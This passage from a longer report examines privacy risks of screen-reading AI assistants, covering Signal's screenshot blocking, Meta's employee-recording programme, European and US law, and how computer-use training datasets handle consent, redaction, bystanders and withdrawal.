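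In November 2026 Signal extended the approach to phones, because assistants on phones had also begun to read the screen. The two versions work differently. On iPhones with iOS 27, a setting called Block Siri AI stops screenshots and screen recordings inside Signal and hides its contents in the app switcher. EFF's *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (2026) notes that the protection is on by default, so users need only update the app. *Signal Takes a Radical Step to Block Gemini and Siri* (Rudra, 2026) reports that a user who tries to take a screenshot gets a message with several choices, and can turn the block off permanently or for ten minutes.

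On Android, Signal turns on a general screenshot block only when it detects an assistant asking to read the screen. On many manufacturers' versions of Android, Signal can't detect that a screenshot attempt has failed, so a permanent block would make screenshots fail with no explanation. When the block comes on, a prompt offers to turn it off again. If the user accepts, the prompt doesn't return for 90 days, according to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026), which draws on Signal's source code. Users can also turn on the same block themselves beforehand.

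| Device | What Signal does | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 | Blocks all screenshots by default | Screenshots on other people's devices |
| iPhone, iOS 27 | Blocks all screenshots by default | Files on the device |
| Android | Blocks screenshots once it detects an assistant | Phones on which it can't detect one; notifications, if the user lets an agent read them |
| Mac | Nothing yet | Screenshots, unless the user excludes Signal from Siri AI |

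Signal's screenshot blocking does not cover the Mac because macOS protects windows against continuous recording but gives Signal no reliable way to stop single screenshots, which is how most agents read an app. Signal advises Mac users to add it to Apple's list of excluded apps, but that list applies only to Apple's own assistant.

Whittaker calls the remedy incomplete because an agent can still reach files on the device, and a fix for the Mac would not change that. Agents can also get data through notifications, as one did in the Muse tests. Signal has therefore asked Apple, Google and Microsoft to give developers a documented way to keep AI away from an app's screen, files, notifications and programming interfaces without crippling the app.

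Signal's block on screen capture works only on the device where it runs, and every participant in a chat has a copy of the messages. If each member of a group independently had a 90 per cent chance of using a phone with a working block, the chance that everyone was covered would be 81 per cent for two people and about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰) for ten. Most groups of ten would therefore include at least one uncovered phone. Its owner may not use an assistant that records the screen, but the other members have no way to check.

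The block still helps Tom because it protects his words from Ana's assistant by default, so she no longer has to act to protect them. If she tries to turn it off, the app warns her that she would be exposing her contacts too, but Tom has no say in her choice. Signal already lets people set messages to disappear for everyone in a chat, and it could treat the screenshot block the same way, so that one member's choice applied to all. Members could then no longer take screenshots to save an address or keep evidence of a threat, and a determined person could still photograph the screen with another phone.

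### The case for letting assistants read the screen

The companies have not answered Signal publicly. Microsoft and Google declined to comment and Apple did not immediately respond, according to Smalley (2026), in *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data*, so their position has to be inferred from their products. Whittaker reports that Google and Apple are in talks with Signal, and she is cautiously optimistic about them.

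The main argument for letting assistants see the screen is that it makes them more useful. *Signal is blocking screenshots* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Gemini can order food and book rides in other companies' apps, and that Google began bringing similar abilities to Macs the day before Signal's announcement. An assistant that can't see the screen can do this only in apps whose developers have built a connection for it. People who have trouble reading or typing may benefit most.

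The second argument is about who controls the opt-out. Signal asks for one controlled by developers. If every developer had one, a shop could block assistants that compare prices and a bank could push its own chatbot, while the phone's owner would have no say. Apple's exclusion list gives the choice to the owner, which EFF wanted, in Klosowski's words, "even if that comes at the 'cost'" of some features. A user who excludes a messaging app can no longer ask Siri AI to read its messages aloud or reply to them, and EFF sees this loss as a sign that the setting works.

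Apple also appears to have changed the permissions that outside agents use. According to Bot Mutiny, Apple said during the Reuters investigation that a macOS update had restricted the accessibility route and added permissions aimed at agents.

Letting the phone's owner choose which apps to exclude doesn't resolve Signal's complaint, which is partly about people who don't own the phone. If Ana leaves Signal off her exclusion list, Apple's design follows her wishes without considering those of Tom, whose messages appear on her screen. A developer's opt-out is a crude way to represent Tom's interests, but nobody else in the system currently represents them. One compromise would be to exclude messaging apps by default and let the owner include them after a warning that other people's words are involved. Google's settings don't allow this because they turn screen reading on or off for all apps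 together.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Employees usually have less choice than Ana, and their employer has more power over them than any app maker does. Meta ran the most prominent test of this in 2026, collecting data to train AI models rather than to help the people it recorded.

Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) to employees in April. Software on the work computers of US-based staff recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and took occasional screenshots, on a designated list of apps and websites. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, reports that Meta's models struggled with basic computer tasks, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, and needed real examples. A memo told staff they could help by just doing their daily work.

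Meta had a serious reason to record employees' work, since developers have plenty of text to train on but few recordings of people operating software. Recordings of ordinary work also show hesitations and detours that staged ones lack. Meta said that safeguards would protect sensitive content, that the data would serve no other purpose, and that managers would not use it in performance reviews.

Employees did not think this was enough. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes from their internal discussions. They asked how the company would avoid capturing the personal data of Meta's users, or their own health and financial records, since the tool could monitor their use of Gmail. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, confirmed that Gmail was on the approved list and suggested not checking personal e-mail on a work computer. When employees asked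 what sort of privacy review the project had been through, he answered, "the usual kind?" When one asked about opting out, he wrote, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop."

In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, and a memo from Bosworth described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Some staff concluded that they were supplying the training data for their own replacements. They also feared that the tool would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, among other things.

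More than 1,800 employees signed a petition to scrap the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). That is a little over 2 per cent of a workforce of about 80,000, but the tool covered only its American employees, and signing a petition against one's employer during layoffs takes courage.

In June Meta let employees pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes when they handled something sensitive, and HNGN's *Meta Scales Back Plan To Track Employee's Computer Activity* (2026) reports that staff doing sensitive work also got limited opt-outs. The petitioners said these concessions did not go far enough. Like OpenAI's pause, Meta's requires the employee to anticipate the private moment. It also doesn't protect the people on the other end of the conversation. If one engineer pauses before discussing a colleague's illness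 and the colleague doesn't, the software can still record the exchange on the colleague's machine.

On 22 June Meta halted the programme altogether, after an engineer discovered that people across the company could access data collected through MCI. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing documents seen by Reuters, that the data included private conversations, performance data and transcriptions. Meta's assurance had covered only the company's intended uses of the data, and a promise that managers won't use a record in reviews means little if any manager can open it.

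Business Standard, citing Business Insider, reported in mid-September that MCI was still suspended. Meta described it as paused, not cancelled, and indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. The company has not explained how it used the data it had already collected or whether it trained any model on that data, so staff who would refuse next time can't tell whether data from the first round has already been used in training.

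### Data protection in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all three groups and requires a company to have a lawful ground for handling their personal data. Consent is one such ground, but it is valid only if it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Silence or a box ticked in advance doesn't count. People must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

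Consent from users such as Ana can probably meet this standard, even though they can't foresee what their screens will show. The regulation requires consent to be specific to a purpose, and a person can understand "search my own past activity" on the first day. "Improve our services" is much vaguer. Consent also doesn't exempt a company from data minimisation, so Ana's agreement to let the assistant remember her bills would not by itself justify storing a year of pictures of everything else.

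The GDPR doesn't apply to a person's purely personal or household activity, so if Ana records her own laptop for her own use, Tom probably has no claim against her. The exemption wouldn't cover her if she recorded her screen for work. In the Ryneš case of 2014, the EU's Court of Justice held that it did not cover a man whose home security camera also filmed the public street. Even when the exemption applies, companies that provide the means for household processing remain bound by the regulation.

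Tom could therefore have rights against a company that summarises Ana's screen on its servers. He has not consented, so the company would need some other ground, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs his. A legitimate interest is not enough for health data, for which the regulation requires explicit consent or one of a short list of exceptions. None of the exceptions obviously fits a biopsy result that ended up in a summary of an electricity payment. If the recorder and its models run entirely on Ana's laptop, Tom is better protected in practice, but there may be no company handling his data and so nobody for him to complain to.

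European guidance on consent is most explicit about employees. The GDPR's recitals, which guide its interpretation, warn against relying on consent where one party has clear power over the other. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, considers employee consent a problem for most processing at work, because people who fear the consequences of refusing are not choosing freely. Meta's offer to make MCI optional might therefore not be enough in Europe. An employer would usually have to argue a legitimate interest instead and show that the collection is necessary. Paid volunteers using dummy accounts could provide recordings of people choosing from dropdown menus, so it is hard to argue that recording employees' Gmail is necessary.

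*Why every click you make at work*, an analysis for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, explains that an employee can demand to know what an employer collects and on what legal basis, and that the Irish regulator will ask for the employer's written risk assessment if someone complains. The analysis acknowledges that these rights are weak because most workers are in no position to be the test case, and it recommends using them collectively.

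According to RTÉ's analysis, the EU's AI Act would also treat performance monitoring at work as high-risk from August 2026, with duties to assess risks, keep humans in charge and notify workers. The European Commission had proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so that date was uncertain. The analysis places tools like MCI in the high-risk category, but this is debatable because Meta said it would not use the data to judge performance, and a tool that only gathers training examples may fall outside the definition. The exposure in June shows that this distinction can quickly break down in practice.

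### Recording law in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, and the rules most often cited against recording date from the era of telephone taps. The federal Wiretap Act allows a person to record a conversation if one party consents, so Ana can consent to the recording of her own chats. But California and several other states require everyone's consent to record confidential conversations.

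Those laws fit screen recorders badly. Federal courts have generally read the ban on interception as covering only messages in transit, whereas a recorder captures Tom's words after they have arrived. A recorder that reads the live captions of a video call comes closer to what the laws were written to prohibit, and a Californian on that call would have a better argument than Tom does. Courts have yet to settle whether software that reads captions this way "records" a conversation in the legal sense.

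Employees in the United States have little legal protection from monitoring. Employers may generally monitor their own computers, although a few states require them to give notice, and New York requires written notice at hiring. RTÉ's analysis cites a 2023 survey by Resume Builder, a careers website, in which 96 per cent of American firms with remote staff used some form of monitoring software. Firms that answer such surveys may not be typical, but even a much lower figure would mean that workplace monitoring is common.

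### What regulators have done

Regulators have acted more firmly against employers than against the makers of assistants. When Microsoft announced Windows Recall in May 2024, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office said it was asking the company about its safeguards. Microsoft withdrew the first version within weeks, but complaints from researchers and customers are enough to explain the withdrawal without the regulator's enquiries.

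France's data protection authority fined Amazon €32 million over a system for monitoring warehouse workers that the regulator found excessively intrusive. In December 2024 it fined a property company €40,000 for software that tracked employees' inactivity and regularly took screenshots of their computers. Because the second case concerned screenshots of office work, it is the closest thing to a ruling on the practice that Meta later adopted in America.

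Meta's tracking did not extend to Europe. Platformer attributes this to European privacy law and worker protections, which it says prevent such monitoring. Meta has not given this as its reason, but the rules on employee consent make it plausible.

Apple's Siri AI is not available on iPhones and iPads in the EU or in mainland China, according to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026), which gives no reason for either. Privacy law may not explain its absence in the EU, because business customers in Europe can use Computer History, so European rules evidently do not keep out every assistant that reads what is on a screen.

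## How computer-use datasets handle privacy, and what they leave out

Like Meta, university researchers need recordings of people using software. They collect recorded screens and actions into computer-use datasets, which are used to train or test computer-use agents. They publish many of these datasets, so anyone who downloads one can see any private details left in it.

Researchers can avoid most of this risk by hiring people to carry out assigned tasks on test accounts. These staged recordings show how to book a flight, but not how someone books one while answering a message and checking whether their salary has arrived. Recordings of ordinary computer use include those details, which make them both more useful and more private.

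### What staging costs

How much an agent loses by learning from staged data depends on what it has to learn. Staged data work well for teaching it to find the right button. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (Feizi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes GroundCUA, a collection of staged desktop tasks in which annotators labelled almost every button, menu and icon on the screen. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 700,000 of its examples found the right spot in 71.8 per cent of cases, averaged over four benchmarks. JEDI-7B, a model of the same size, averaged 63.9 per cent after training on 9 million examples from a collection that relied on computer-generated interfaces.

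An assistant that has to judge when someone wants help needs different evidence. *ProAgentBench* tests this judgment on recordings of people's everyday computer use. It measures how unevenly people turn to AI chatbots, using a burstiness score of (σ − μ) / (σ + μ), where μ is the average gap between requests and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. Perfectly regular requests score −1, random ones score about 0, and the score approaches 1 when long silences separate clusters of requests. People's requests scored 0.787, so σ was more than eight times μ. When a language model decided at the same moments whether to ask for help, its requests scored 0.166, and σ was only about 1.4 times μ.

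The researchers then trained two small models on 741 real examples and, separately, on 741 invented ones. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model correctly judged whether the user wanted help. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | No extra training | Invented examples | Real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 57.3 | 62.1 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 51.7 | 54.8 | 63.5 |

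The test questions came from the same collection as the real examples, which gave the real examples an advantage. Even so, the gap of 9 to 12 points is large and explains why researchers keep recording real people despite the privacy risk.

### Test accounts and sandboxes

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) is among the oldest and most carefully staged computer-use datasets. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, demonstrated 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. They used a remote sandbox, an isolated environment the researchers controlled, so nothing on their own computers could appear in the recordings. The researchers supplied anonymous accounts and told workers not to enter personal data. They also added a "fake click", which the software recorded but didn't carry out, so workers could demonstrate posting a comment or making an appointment without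 disturbing the site's real users.

These precautions matter because Mind2Web stores each page's code and a log of the network traffic along with screenshots. Such logs can include the cookies that keep someone signed in to a website. A stranger might be able to use a log from Ana's laptop to get into her accounts, whereas a log from the sandbox would at worst give access to a test account.

Test accounts tend to be empty, though, and an agent that has only seen an empty inbox may struggle with a full one. *OmniACT* (2024), another collection of staged tasks, used dummy accounts filled with content that mimics a real user's. This makes the screens more realistic, but how realistic depends on how well people can invent the content.

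GroundCUA's privacy protection depends more on the choice of software. About 70 annotators at a data-labelling company, most in India and Latin America, devised and performed more than 10,000 everyday tasks in 87 open-source programs. The dataset has 55,568 screenshots with 3.56 million labelled elements, an average of 64 per screen. Feizi and colleagues report that they collected no PII during annotation, and cite the programs' open-source licences as one of their privacy protections.

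However, a licence covers the program, not the messages or documents open in it. The 87 programs include the messenger Signal, the social network Mastodon, the password manager Bitwarden and the accounting program GnuCash. Mastodon displays posts by real people, and an annotator who signed in to Signal with a personal phone number would have recorded personal chats. The annotators may well have used test accounts with invented content, but Feizi and colleagues don't describe the accounts. Their assurance also refers to the annotation of screenshots, which came from earlier screen recordings that the researchers planned to release as well.

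Outside researchers could check the claim fairly easily by searching the labels for e-mail addresses, phone numbers and people's names, since the labels contain the names or text of nearly everything visible on screen.

### Staged tasks on people's own computers

*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentNet, a dataset of 22,625 tasks that contributors performed on their own Windows, Mac and Linux computers. The tasks average 18.6 steps and involve more than 140 applications and 190 websites, including WhatsApp, Gmail and Slack. Although the tasks were staged, the computers had the contributors' own bookmarks, file names and notifications on them. The recorder saved a video of the screen, the mouse and keyboard input, and the accessibility tree, and a browser plugin saved the code of web pages, so a private message could end up in several of these records.

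The project protected contributors in four steps:

1. Contributors agreed to a consent form that described the recording and forbade them to record private or sensitive information.
2. The recording stayed on the contributor's computer until the contributor chose to upload it, and the contributor could review all of it beforehand.
3. A member of the research team checked the uploaded task.
4. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, rated the task's privacy sensitivity as none, low, medium or high.

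The team rejected tasks that contained private information.

The best feature of this design is that contributors review their recordings before uploading them, so nobody else sees what they remove. This is practical because the recordings are short, at about ten tasks an hour. But contributors will probably watch the video and skip the accessibility tree, which is long, hard to read and often includes text that never appeared on the screen.

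The GPT-4o check is weaker than it sounds, because the model read a written account of each step instead of looking at the screenshots. If Tom's banner appeared while Ana was recording a spreadsheet task, and the account mentioned only the spreadsheet, GPT-4o could not have noticed the banner. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the observations and reasoning in these accounts from the screenshots, so the images seem to have gone to a second company before the privacy check.

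Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o also raised false alarms, for instance when a password box was visible but empty. Human reviewers corrected these. They might also rate a task as low or no risk if it showed only an e-mail address, which is reasonable if the address is the contributor's but less so if it is a colleague's.

Asking for informed consent also affected who took part. Wang and colleagues note that their data exclude people who understood the risks and declined, and they accept this as a consequence of collecting data responsibly. Agents trained on AgentNet therefore learn from people who are relatively relaxed about being recorded, and who may have different things on their screens than those who declined.

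### A month of ordinary computer use

ProAgentBench's participants, mostly students, let a recorder save one frame a second during their unstaged, everyday computer use over about a month. The recordings cover more than 500 hours, or about 1.8 million frames before the researchers removed duplicates.

During recording, the software filtered out sensitive applications such as banking and medical programs. Qwen3-VL-Plus, a vision-language model, then checked every remaining screenshot for names, contact details, identity and bank card numbers, passwords and faces, and recommended whether to keep, blur or delete it. Participants reviewed the frames the model marked as fit to keep and could delete any of them without giving a reason. Finally, a program searched for known patterns and for suspicious words in window titles. The researchers permanently deleted high-risk frames, replaced each with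 a short description of the scene, and deleted the original OCR text.

These methods complement one another because a model can find a phone number that a tired participant overlooks, and a participant can recognise that a message like Tom's is private. The last stage also included a second check of the frames next to deleted ones when several frames from the same event had been deleted, which helps catch secrets that appear in many consecutive frames.

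The human review can't have been as thorough as it sounds, though. Reviewing 1.8 million frames at one second each would take 500 hours, as long as the recording itself. Removing duplicates would have shortened the job, but many participants probably still approved frames in batches.

The researchers list Qwen3-VL-Plus among their closed-source models, so the first stage of privacy protection presumably sent participants' frames to the servers of the company that runs the model before the participants had reviewed them.

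Some private information is stored alongside the frames. The dataset's database includes window titles and the text of conversations with AI chatbots, which account for 7,222 of its 28,528 events. Some participants' folders may contain copies of screenshots left over from privacy processing. Some entries also include the full file path from the participant's computer. A path inside a user's folder normally contains the account name, which is often the person's own name. The dataset's creators don't specify which of these files approved researchers receive and which the public can download.

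They acknowledge that the heavy filtering may bias the collection towards less sensitive work. An assistant trained on it will have had few examples to learn from of people dealing with banks or doctors, although many people would want help with these tasks and a mistake could do serious harm.

### Phone screens on secure servers

Stanford University's Human Screenome Project protects its data mainly by keeping them in-house. Its recorder saves a frame every five seconds while a participant's phone is in use, and one of its collections contains about 170 million screenshots from 257 adults.

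*Person-Specific Analyses of Smartphone Use and Mental Health* (Cerit, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that collected 6.7 million screenshots from five participants over a year. Participants signed an electronic consent form and a separate authorisation under American health-privacy law, and an icon on the phone showed when the recorder was running. The software encrypted the screenshots before sending them to university servers approved for high-risk personal data, where only a few researchers could open the raw images. *Balancing media selections over time* reports the same encrypted transfer for a separate sample of 178 adults. According to the *Features* page for Stanford Screenomics' software, participants can pause and resume collection at any time.

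These safeguards allow research that staged data could not support, because people cannot act out their own habits on request. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) used 1.9 million of the screenshots, taken from 20 people who had used their phones for at least an hour every day for four weeks in 2021. A model turned the images into about 360,000 short descriptions of what the people did, such as banking, messaging, shopping and playing games. The researchers then trained a system called LongNAP to predict each person's next actions, and 17.1 per cent of its predictions matched well with what the person did next.

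Even here, Shaikh and colleagues sent the screens to an outside company's model. They used Google's Gemini to write the descriptions, through a private connection to Google Cloud, the only cloud service their university had approved for health information. They trained LongNAP on computers their team managed.

Keeping the frames on a server doesn't prevent researchers from publishing what the frames reveal. Shaikh and colleagues print some of the notes that LongNAP wrote about individual participants, including one who used the phone almost entirely to fill in surveys and another who spent the days looking at houses for sale. They removed the place name from the second note. Cerit and colleagues list the age, sex, race, region, education, marital status and income band of each of their five participants, along with each person's two-week periods of clinical risk for depression and anxiety.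 A stranger probably couldn't identify anyone from these details, but a relative who knew that someone had taken part might recognise that person and learn about their mental health.

### Comparing the five projects

The table lists what each group of researchers reports about its own project. "Not stated" means that they don't address the point, though they may have taken steps they didn't report.

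| | Mind2Web | GroundCUA | AgentNet | ProAgentBench | Human Screenome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real or staged use | Staged, on real websites | Staged, in open-source programs | Staged, on contributors' own computers | Real computer use | Real phone use |
| Consent | Consent form | Not stated | Consent form with a ban on recording private material | Briefing on the data, purpose, publication and safeguards | Electronic consent form and health-data authorisation |
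| Redaction | Not stated; test accounts instead | Not stated | Rejection of whole tasks by staff, with a GPT-4o check | Blurring or deletion by a model, participants and rules | Removal of identifying details before analysis; method not stated |
| Leakage after cleaning | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Bystanders | Fake clicks, to avoid disturbing other users | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, though the filter looks for names and faces | Not stated |
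| Withdrawal and deletion | Not stated | Not stated | Contributors can hold back a recording; later deletion not stated | Withdrawal at any time, deletion within seven days | Participants can pause collection; deletion not stated |
| Place of raw frames | Remote sandbox during recording; later storage not stated | Not stated | Contributor's computer until upload; later storage not stated | Not stated; access for approved researchers only | Secure university servers |
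| Public data | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not all the training data | Cleaned version only | No |

None of the projects reports how much private material remained after cleaning, which anyone deciding whether to contribute to one of these datasets would want to know. ProAgentBench describes a manual check of 100 randomly chosen events, but that check was for the accuracy of the labels.

Measuring leakage need not take long. If a share *p* of the cleaned frames still contains something private, the chance that *n* randomly chosen frames are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. Reviewers who found nothing private in 3,000 random frames could therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.1 per cent of all the cleaned frames contained private material. At ten seconds a frame, this would take about eight hours. The result would still allow for up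 to 1,800 private frames in a collection of 1.8 million, but contributors would have an upper limit to consider.

Researchers could also plant invented secrets in the raw frames and count how many remain after cleaning, as Negi and Beshane did to test their filter. This shows which kinds of secret get through, but only among the kinds the researchers think to plant. Without either test, outsiders have to guess how well the cleaning worked from the performance of similar tools. In GUIGuard-Bench, vision-language models failed to locate most of the private items on desktop screens. ProAgentBench's model had an easier task because it only needed to flag risky frames, but its researchers should still have measured what it missed.

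### The people who never signed

Bystanders get little more attention than leakage. Mind2Web has little need for a bystander policy because its sandbox uses an anonymous account with no contacts, and its simulated clicks don't affect the sites' other users. The problem is much larger for collections that include real message lists. If each of the 257 adults in the Human Screenome data received messages from 50 different people during the recording, the data would include about 12,850 people who never agreed to be recorded.

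*Improving the Science of Adolescent Social Media and Mental Health* lists the identifying content of teenagers who did not consent among the ethical concerns about screen recording and donated social media data.

ProAgentBench's filter looks for names, phone numbers and faces, so it removes some information about other people as well as the participant. But the participant makes the final decision about each frame. If Ana took part, she would decide whether Tom's message stayed in the collection, and her consent doesn't cover him any more than it does when she uses an assistant.

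Duties that protect participants can also affect bystanders. Cerit and colleagues trained their staff as mandated reporters, who must by law report certain dangers such as child abuse. Staff told the senior researchers about any content that suggested legal, medical or social risks. This is a sensible way to protect participants, but it also means that someone who confides in a participant by text could be reported by researchers they have never heard of.

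None of the five projects closes this gap, although researchers could narrow it without asking every correspondent for permission. A dataset for teaching an agent to operate a messaging app needs the chat layout and the user's clicks, but seldom the other person's real words. The cleaning software could replace incoming messages with invented ones of similar length. This would destroy the evidence in research on how people respond to particular messages, such as a study of mental health, so those researchers would have to rely more on secure storage.

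### Synthetic screens and restricted access

Synthetic screens expose nobody's personal data, so researchers can publish them freely. They are also better than real screens for some purposes. WebPII's invented shopping pages, for example, come with exact labels, which makes them good training data for a privacy filter.

Invented screens are a poor substitute for measuring how a filter or an assistant performs in daily life. They contain only the private details someone thought to include, so a filter can pass every test and still fail on a combination nobody imagined, such as a medical message over a payment form. The ProAgentBench results suggest a similar limit for assistants, since training on invented examples improved the two models by only about 3 and 5 points.

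*Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models* sensibly combines real screenshots with synthetic images. Before participants consented, the researchers told them that the software might capture sensitive material. The researchers keep the real screenshots private, and they trained and tested their models on them in a secure computing environment. To interpret their results, they used synthetic images that contained no participant data, each labeled as synthetic, so the public could see examples without seeing anyone's phone.

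Restricted access works better than synthetic data for studying ordinary behaviour, but it makes the research harder to check. Few outsiders can repeat an analysis of the Human Screenome data or search the images for problems the original team missed. A single store of 170 million screenshots is also an attractive target for attackers, and its safety depends on the university protecting it for as long as the data exist.

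ProAgentBench gives raw frames to approved researchers who sign an agreement and releases a cleaned version to everyone else. The licence forbids commercial use, attempts to identify participants, and any monitoring or profiling of users. This is a reasonable compromise if the cleaning works, but nobody has counted what the filters miss, and a licence can't stop someone who intends to break it. Researchers could reduce this risk by running outsiders' models on a secure server and returning only the scores, so that other teams could compare assistants on real data without receiving any frames.

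### Withdrawing after release

A participant who changes her mind before uploading a recording can delete it. After that, she depends on the researchers' procedures. Among the five datasets, only ProAgentBench explicitly promises to delete a participant's data, all of it within seven days. It doesn't explain whether this covers copies already given to approved outsiders, but the agreements those outsiders sign could require them to delete their copies too.

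Publishing a dataset removes most of that control. Mind2Web's training data carry a Creative Commons Attribution licence, according to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The licence is irrevocable, so people who already have a copy may keep using and sharing it even if the original authors stop offering it. Hugging Face also hosts a copy under another user's account, which was downloaded 62 times in one month. Taking down the official version would not affect that copy or any that people have saved on their own computers.

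A public dataset's licence doesn't waive anyone's privacy rights. Someone in Europe who found her own data in one could still ask everyone who has a copy to delete it, but she would have to find them first, and no one has a list. This matters little for Mind2Web, whose workers used test accounts in a sandbox, but more for AgentNet, which is also public and shows contributors' own desktops.

Withdrawing data is even harder once a model has been trained on it. Each training example slightly changes a very large number of the model's weights, the numerical values that determine its answers. Every other example changes the same weights, so nobody can simply cut out one person's contribution. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without that person's data.

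AgentNet illustrates how much work it can take to delete a contributor's data. Wang and colleagues trained two of their models on 41,428 recorded tasks, about 18,800 more than they published. Their 634 contributors supplied an average of 38 accepted tasks each. To fully honour one contributor's request, the team would have to retrain its models to remove a fraction of a per cent of the data. Versions that other people had already downloaded would stay in use.

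Typed text needs particular care because the recordings include the exact words typed, and training teaches the model to produce the same actions. About 8 per cent of the actions are typed text, or roughly 35,000 entries in the published tasks. If a contributor typed a real home address into a form, training would push the model towards typing that address on similar forms. A single example would probably have little effect, but the model could memorise an address that a contributor typed in many tasks.

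Developers can plan for participants to withdraw by keeping each person's contributions apart. Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate version of LongNAP for each of their 20 participants using LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights and leaves the original model unchanged. If a participant withdrew, the team could delete that person's added weights and stored notes without changing the other 19 versions.

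Training a separate model for each person also predicted behaviour better. For the five people on whom both designs were tested, the individual models averaged 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a shared model trained on ten other people averaged about 0.26. The comparison favours the individual models because the shared one had no training data from those five people, but at least for personal prediction, separate training need not give worse results. It is less suitable for agents that must operate any program for anyone, because they learn from the combined examples of many people. Shaikh and colleagues also warn that training and running a separate set of weights for every user would be difficult on a large scale.

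Contributors to a public dataset should therefore know that they can withdraw their data only until it is published. Researchers could state this in the consent form and wait about a month between the last recording and publication. During that time, each contributor could review their cleaned data as it would be released and decide whether to leave it in.
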